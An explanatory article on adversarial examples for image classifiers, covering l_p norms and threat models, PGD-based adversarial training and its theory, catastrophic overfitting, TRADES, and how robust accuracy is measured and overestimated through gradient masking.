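# Adversarial training inside l_p balls, and whether the geometry of natural data explains its success

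## What are adversarial examples and l_p balls?

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In the best-known cases, the change to a photograph is too faint for a person to notice, but a network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy an unrelated label. To make classifiers withstand such changes, adversarial training trains them on adversarial examples with the correct labels. Most of the research uses images because pixel values are easy to alter and anyone can check whether the picture still shows the same thing.

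### Classifiers and their gradients

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour image. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. An image with d values is then a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The classifier f divides this cube into decision regions, each containing all the points that receive the same label. The surfaces where regions meet form the decision boundary.

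The classifiers are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable parameters θ. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the network does on an image x with correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Standard training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and adjusts θ to reduce the average loss on unaltered training images.

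An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x, called the input gradient. It has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.

Three collections of labelled images recur in this research:

- MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 grey pixels (784 values).
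- CIFAR-10, from Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, each with 32 × 32 colour pixels (3,072 values).
- ImageNet is far larger, with millions of photographs in hundreds of object categories in the version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, document.

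### The discovery

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces them to 1988, and to work in 2004 on spam filters. The modern subject dates from 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find changes to an input that make a classifier mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, and coined the name "adversarial examples". In one demonstration, AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, labels a row of varied photographs "ostrich" after such changes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (published in 2013, online in 2017), lowered a classifier's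 score step by step while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They turned a handwritten 3 into a "7", and found that adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords almost always got malicious PDF files past a linear malware detector.

### Norms and balls

A norm defines "small" by measuring the size of the perturbation δ = x′ − x, where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. For p ≥ 1, the l_p norm raises the absolute value of each entry of δ to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Three cases matter in practice. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l_2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. The l_infinity norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest absolute change to any single value.

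An l_p ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input, with distance measured by an l_p norm. The radius ε is the perturbation budget. In two dimensions the l_2 ball is a disc, the l_infinity ball a square and the l_1 ball a square standing on its corner. In thousands of dimensions these shapes differ enormously, as two changes to a CIFAR-10 image show:

| Norm | All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | One pixel goes from black to white |
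|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| l_2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| l_infinity | 0.031 | 1 |

The two changes have almost the same l_2 length. In the l_infinity norm the single white pixel is 32 times larger, and in the l_1 norm it is 32 times smaller. So a claim of robustness is hard to interpret unless both the norm and the budget are specified.

The common l_infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker move each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The resulting l_2 distance is at most √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. This is roughly 3% of the diagonal of the cube of possible images, which runs from all black to all white and has length √3,072, or about 55. The percentage stays the same at higher resolutions while the l_2 distance grows, reaching about 12 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Budgets on MNIST are much larger. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant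 to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which gave adversarial training its standard form, used 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white.

Random changes of this size have very little effect. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion on MNIST as the root-mean-square change per pixel. For a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training digits to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

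A linear classifier shows why the direction of a perturbation can matter so much. Suppose its score for a label is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When the weights are equal in size, the attacker's change is √d times the typical random change, where d is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave linearly in this way, while earlier suggestions had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting.

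### What the attacker may do and know

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also include the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or too easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one.

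In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, and so can compute input gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attackers can estimate gradients from repeated queries, or they can attack a substitute network of their own and use the resulting examples on the target. Such examples often transfer to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one MNIST network, and a smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation, on the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

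Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes to an input within an l_p ball. Carlini and colleagues call the l_p threat model "highly limited", but defend it as an exercise with a precise answer. They argue that a classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too, although success inside the ball does not guarantee success against those threats.

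### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it gives the correct label at every point in the surrounding ball. The whole ball must therefore fit inside the decision region of the correct label, which is a much stronger requirement than classifying the centre correctly. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with a scatter of points that a straight line separates perfectly. When each point is expanded into a small square, the line cuts through several squares, and separating them requires a much more winding boundary.

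Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass over the test set, but robust accuracy is usually impossible to compute exactly because each ball contains too many images to check. With 8-bit pixel values, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels within a ball of radius 8/255, so the ball can contain about 10^3780 images. Testing random samples from the ball does not help much, because failures may be rare. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

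Researchers therefore attack each test image and measure how often the network still classifies the result correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the network on more images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, a white-box attack that took a single gradient step reduced its accuracy to 56.1%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and projects back into the ball after each one, reduced it to 45.8%. PGD examples computed on an independently trained copy of the network reduced it to 64.2%. The three accuracies under attack are for the same network and the same ball, so only the lowest is a fair estimate of the network's robustness.

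Some studies record the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image, instead of fixing a budget in advance. They then report a summary of these sizes, such as the average or median.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

"Gets it wrong" can also be defined in more than one way. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions in use, each comparing the classifier's label for the altered input with something different. We write c(x) for the true label of x.

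- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The altered input gets a different label from the original input, whether or not either label is right.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The altered input gets a label that is wrong for the altered input itself.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The altered input gets a label that is wrong for the original input.

If the classifier labels the original input correctly, so that f(x) = c(x), the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are equivalent. If no change within the ball alters the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x), the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. When both conditions hold, all three are equivalent.

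Otherwise, the definitions can give very different results. A perfect classifier, which gives every possible input its true label, has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, however large the budget. Under the other two definitions, it has them whenever a ball crosses a true boundary between classes, because the classifier correctly changes its answer there.

Diochnos and colleagues showed that the opposite mismatch can also occur, using a toy problem. Inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label is "yes" when every bit on a certain short list is 1. Suppose the true list has 2 bits and the classifier has learned a list of 20 that includes them. An attacker has to flip about 10 bits on average to change the classifier's prediction, so it looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. But an attacker never needs more than 3 flips to make it wrong. Turning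 on the 2 bits that matter makes the true answer "yes", while the classifier still outputs "no" because at least one of the other 18 bits is almost always 0.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for this reason. However, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, true labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable. Researchers measure robust accuracy with the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the original image's label. Using that label is harmless as long as the ball is too small to change what the picture shows, which is a safe assumption in nearly all cases for photographs at 8/255. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) judge the three definitions nearly equivalent in practice for accurate classifiers. The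 assumption fails for large budgets. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can recover a digit from that.

### The puzzle

Adversarial training can make a network much more robust. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, an MNIST network with standard training had 99.2% accuracy on clean images but only 6.4% under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3. After adversarial training, the same kind of network had 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Adversarial training also helped on CIFAR-10, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images.

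Several theorems seem to rule out even this much. They show that for some distributions of high-dimensional data, nearly every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong. This holds for any classifier, however it was trained.

One proposed reconciliation is that natural images are not spread out in the way the theorems assume. Nearly every point in the CIFAR-10 cube looks like coloured static, and pictures of horses probably take up only a tiny part of the volume. Pal and colleagues proved, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recount, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. This would remove the contradiction, but it would not yet explain why training on attacked images should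 find such a classifier, or why on CIFAR-10 it gets less than halfway to one.

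## How does adversarial training work?

Before each weight update, adversarial training uses an attack to alter the training images so that they raise the network's loss. The network is then trained on the altered images with their original labels, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in standard training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried this in 2014 with an attack that took a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues later started from an optimisation problem, used a stronger attack to solve it approximately, and obtained networks that also withstood attacks not used in training.

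### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for parameters θ that minimise E[L(θ, x, y)], the average loss over images x and labels y. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss in the ball around it:

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, which in Mądry and colleagues' experiments is the l_infinity ball of radius ε. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding, for fixed θ, the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss on one image. The outer minimisation is the problem of finding parameters that keep the loss low even at those perturbations. Statisticians and engineers have studied such problems for decades as robust optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues trace to Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

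The objective does not depend on any particular attack. If the highest cross-entropy loss in a ball is below ln 2, about 0.69, the network gives the correct label more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so no allowed perturbation can fool it. This guarantee requires knowing the true maximum, but training computes the loss only at perturbations that some attack has found.

### A linear classifier, solved exactly

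For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact answer. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a score w·x + b whose sign gives the prediction. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right. As in the earlier linear example, the worst perturbation moves every pixel value by the full ε in the harmful direction. In symbols, δ_i = −ε y sign(w_i), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖_1. (In an l_2 ball, the largest possible drop is ε‖w‖_2.)

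If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, then ‖w‖_1 is 30.72. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can lower the margin by about 0.96. Random noise that moves each value by the same 8/255, up or down with equal chance, typically shifts the margin by ε‖w‖_2, or about 0.017. The attacker can therefore flip the predicted label of an image with a margin of 0.5, while random noise would have to shift the margin by almost 29 standard deviations to do the same.

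The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), rises as the margin m falls, so its maximum over the ball is log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖_1)), and the min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation. Each update moves the weight w_i in the direction of y x_i − ε sign(w_i). The first term, from the image, moves the weight towards the sign that agrees with the label, and the second, from the attack, moves it towards zero with constant strength ε. Only pixels whose average association with the label is stronger than ε can keep a nonzero weight. Both effects fade once an image's margin is well above ε‖w‖_1, whereas an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights would keep shrinking them.

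### Projected gradient descent

Neural networks have no such formula. The simplest approximation treats the loss as linear inside the ball, and the argument above then gives x + ε sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y)), where ∇_x L is the input gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. It is exact for a linear classifier. In a network, the gradient changes as the image moves, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. One step of adversarial training with PGD runs as follows:

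1. Take a batch of training images with their labels. For each image x, draw a starting perturbation δ at random, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input, and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Project back into the ball by cutting every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. Cut the pixel values of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
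5. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ, average it over the batch, and move θ a small distance against it.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 with 40 steps of α = 0.01. On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8/255 with 7 steps of 2/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the attack can reach the surface of the ball from the original image and still have steps left to move along it. They gave each image one random start per pass through the data, since the next pass would use a new one.

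### How close does PGD come to the worst case?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard for neural networks. The loss has many local maxima inside a ball, and PGD could easily stop at a poor one.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both standard and adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. An image thus seems to have many different perturbations that are about equally bad, and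 PGD reliably finds one of them.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network trained against PGD should resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand attackers with realistic computing power. One result supporting the conjecture is that a gradient attack with a different loss function left the CIFAR-10 network with 46.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

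Restarting PGD does not guarantee that it finds the highest loss. It reveals only the maxima that gradient steps can reach, and Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. Runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they fool the network when the image is near the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy against PGD with 40 steps and one start, but 89.3% against 100 steps and 20 starts. For about one test image in 25, the first attack, which was as strong as the one used in training, missed an adversarial example that the longer search found.

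### Is the weight update a step in the right direction?

Step 5 treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation changes with θ. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result about functions of the form φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ). It requires S to be compact (closed and bounded, for a ball) and g to have a gradient in θ that is continuous in θ and δ. If a single δ attains the maximum, the gradient of φ is the gradient of g at that δ, so one can ignore the dependence of δ on θ. If several perturbations tie for the maximum, φ may have a kink, and its slope in a direction h is the largest slope g has in that direction among the tied perturbations.

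In practice, these conditions fail in two ways. The loss is not differentiable everywhere, because networks use components such as ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and max-pooling layers. PGD also finds approximate local maxima, not the global one. Mądry and colleagues argued that neither matters much, because training almost never lands exactly on a point where the loss isn't differentiable, and a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against an attacker confined to that region.

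Ties between maximising perturbations are a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a nonzero gradient at any maximising perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the update raises the worst-case loss, however small the step. Cevher gives a one-line version in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*. Let the parameter be a single number θ, let δ range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be θδ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, including δ = 1, where the gradient is 1, so the update moves θ below zero and increases |θ|. The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises when θ moves along the gradient and infers that it must fall when θ moves the other way, but at a kink the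 loss can rise in both directions.

The 100,000 restarts found many distant perturbations with almost the same loss. This helps the inner maximisation, since any of them will do, but it is a problem for the outer minimisation, because the theorem's simple form needs a single maximiser. Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties can cause similar trouble because weight updates have a finite size. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that a step that makes the network less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others of the same image.

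In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre and colleagues proposed computing several adversarial examples per image and combining their gradients into the direction of steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster than PGD training did, but only early in training and only in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations using each batch's statistics). PGD training still does better with the usual combination of ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

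There is also no general proof that alternating between attack and update converges. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a linear classifier and an attacker that take turns responding optimally to each other's last move. They proved that this process may never settle, even though the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. Convergence proofs exist for very wide networks, but they bound the loss under the attack used in training, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss.

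The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily throughout training, and the trained networks resisted attacks with more steps and other loss functions. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise says that although Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, the training works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

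### Why single-step training can fail

FGSM needs only one gradient per image, so training with it would be far cheaper. Mądry and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with two networks, one of them with layers ten times wider, at ε = 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
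| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained with FGSM classify FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, but they misclassify every PGD example. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, which the networks can learn to recognise.

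*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes the underlying flaw. Training against FGSM rewards a low loss at the one point that FGSM picks. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, with no high-loss points nearby, or by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at the original image points in a direction where the loss stays low. The evidence for the second outcome is that even undefended networks easily classify FGSM examples made on FGSM-trained networks.

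The failure is sudden, and Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named it catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed it through a training run on CIFAR-10. For 22 epochs (passes through the training data), FGSM training worked, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ball. If the alignment is 1, the gradient points the same way throughout the ball, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so the gradient at an image barely predicted its direction elsewhere in the ball.

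A very small network can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single layer of four filters and found that, after the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the failure to individual filters in deep networks.

Wong and colleagues found that a random starting point seemed to fix the problem. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, starting FGSM from a random point in the ball instead of the unaltered image raised the trained network's accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 0.00% to 44.01%. Lengthening the step to 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to 0.00%. They suggested that random starts expose the network to more varied perturbations.

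Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by restricting PGD training to perturbations at the corners of the ball, where every value moves by exactly ε. Robust accuracy hardly changed (50.6% against 50.5%), so variety does not seem to matter. They argue instead that a random start followed by a step and a projection gives a shorter perturbation on average, and that the linear approximation is better over short distances. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as the random-start version (45.4% against 45.6%) when both were stopped before any collapse. The random start also stops working as the ball grows, and at ε = 10/255 training with it again ended with 0% accuracy. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start only postpones the collapse on CIFAR-10, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

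A more direct remedy, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign, penalises low gradient alignment during training. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower.

Researchers still debate why gradient descent drifts into this state. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, say that a systematic explanation has been missing. They compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular output, and treat the FGSM perturbation as a weak trigger that reveals the class. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing the many proposed fixes.

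### Why small networks give up

PGD training can also fail when the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units after that, then kept doubling its size. With standard training, even small networks learned to classify digits. With PGD training at ε = 0.3, the smallest ones predicted the same digit for every image.

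Under the adversarial training objective, ignoring the input can be a network's best available option. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 regardless of the input has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, on every image. No attack can raise this loss, because the output never changes. A network that distinguishes between digits has a much higher loss wherever an attack makes it confidently wrong. To get its average loss below 2.3, it has to fit a boundary around whole balls, and a small network may be unable to represent one.

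As the networks grew, the loss under attack fell. The CIFAR-10 results in the table show a similar but uneven benefit. With PGD training, the wide network is 7.9 points more accurate than the simple one on clean images, but only 2.1 points more accurate under PGD. Extra width mostly reduced the drop in clean accuracy caused by PGD training, from 13.3 points to 7.9.

Mądry and colleagues inspected the larger MNIST network and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter compares a pixel with a threshold. Raising a dark pixel by 0.3 doesn't change the filter's output if the pixel stays below the threshold, so much of the attacker's perturbation has no effect on an image that is mostly pure black and white. Mądry and colleagues then built similar filters into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled these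 networks on every test image, so thresholds alone were evidently not enough. Thresholding is also much less useful on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are full of intermediate values.

### TRADES

In the objective of Mądry and colleagues, clean images have no term of their own. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a loss called TRADES that makes the balance adjustable. They start from an identity: the share of images on which an attacker can cause an error equals the share that the classifier already gets wrong plus the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. TRADES has one term for each part:

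minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + β × max over x′ in the ball of D(p(x), p(x′)) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and D measures how much two such lists differ. The usual choice for D, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term trains the network to predict the correct label for the clean image. The second trains it to give nearly the same answer throughout the ball, whether or not that answer is right, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

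The attack now looks for the point where the prediction differs most from the prediction on the clean image, and it does not need the label. It cannot start from the clean image, where D is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a small amount of random noise to it.

The weight β sets the trade-off between the two aims. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and then 81.7%, and raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and then 50.6%. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. An attack with 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy of TRADES only to 56.4%.

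Zhang and colleagues also give a toy example in which the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Points lie on a line, and the label alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that labels every point correctly can be attacked successfully at every point. One that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error. The example depends on the two classes being adjacent, so it does not by itself show that the same conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

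### Cost and current practice

Every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Wong and colleagues estimate that PGD training with N steps takes about N times as much computation as standard training. For the ten-step attack now common on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate a factor of 9 per iteration.

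Adversarial training can be made faster in several ways. "Free" adversarial training, which Wong and colleagues compare with their own method, uses a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeats each batch several times. Wong and colleagues borrowed techniques from competitions in fast standard training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With these techniques, random-start FGSM training took 12 minutes on CIFAR-10 and PGD training with 7 steps took 69 minutes, compared with almost 5,000 minutes for the original PGD network. The 7-step PGD network was somewhat more robust than the FGSM network, with 50.7% accuracy under PGD attack compared with 46.1%.

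Long training causes a separate problem called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images slowly declines. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this gradual decline with the sudden drop of catastrophic overfitting, but links both to the network forgetting features that several classes share. Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat the two as distinct because GradAlign prevents the sudden drop but still leaves a slight decline in longer runs.

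Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace such trouble to the objective itself. The attacker wants a wrong label, but PGD maximises the cross-entropy, and a higher cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong label. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, gives an example with four classes in which the right answer is "dog". One perturbation gives "dog" a probability of 0.49 and "cat" 0.51, which is an error with a loss of 0.71. Another gives "dog" only 0.26 but divides the rest so evenly among the other classes that "dog" is still the most probable. Its loss is 1.35, so an attacker who maximises the loss would choose the perturbation that fails. Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead maximise the gap between the score of a wrong class and the score of the right one, trying each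 wrong class in turn. The network is still trained to minimise the cross-entropy at the resulting point. Cevher's learning curves for this method on CIFAR-10 show no robust overfitting, though running an attack for each wrong class requires more computation.

Most of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks have kept the older framework and improved other parts of training. Bartoldson and colleagues combine TRADES at β = 5 with ten PGD steps of 2/255, slightly softened labels, a running average of the weights, and very large sets of generated training images. Their best network took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train.

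Work published in 2026 still uses the same min-max objective, with PGD for the inner problem, and much of it concerns the loss of clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied the perturbation strength for training images near the decision boundary and found that this barely affected the network's robustness. This suggests that training with a uniform ε loses some clean accuracy by fully perturbing images for which doing so adds very little robustness.

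## How robust are the trained classifiers, and how is that known?

Of the two networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD in 2017, the MNIST network was far more robust than the CIFAR-10 network. They attacked both with FGSM, with PGD, with a variant of PGD that maximises the gap between the best wrong class's score and the right class's score, and with examples made on a second copy of the network:

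| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on the score gap | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD examples from a second copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and the CIFAR-10 network's by 41.5, a result that Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory". The MNIST network's accuracy also collapsed soon after the attack budget passed 0.3, the radius used in training.

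Mądry and colleagues invited others to find stronger attacks on their networks in two public contests, *mnist challenge* and *cifar10 challenge*. They kept the networks' weights secret at first, then released them in late 2017 and ranked the white-box attacks people submitted. Years of further attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 network's measured accuracy only slightly. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack, now the standard set of test attacks, less than 2 points below the 2017 figure. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found that the three best attacks on this network gave results within 0.07 points of one another.

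Many other defences from the same years had equally good results in their original papers but kept almost no accuracy once someone attacked them properly.

### Tightening the upper bound

PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the CIFAR-10 network's 45.8% accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. PGD alone cannot show how far below the bound the true value lies.

If an image counts as robust only when every attack on it fails, adding a second attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but not raise it. Two attacks that each leave a network with 50% accuracy could together leave it with anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how many images both attacks succeed on. A varied set of attacks can therefore give a much tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than a longer run of one attack. For example, the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues kept 56.4% accuracy under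 PGD with 1,000 steps, but RobustBench lists it at 53.08% under AutoAttack.

### Gradient masking

The bound can be very loose if the attack relies on gradients and the network shows gradient masking, meaning that its input gradient does not lead to adversarial examples that exist nearby. The FGSM-trained networks in the previous section learned a form of gradient masking that stopped one-step attacks but not PGD. Other forms stop PGD as well.

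A simple way to cause masking is to round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the decision boundary has hardly moved, and a perturbation computed by another method will still cross it.

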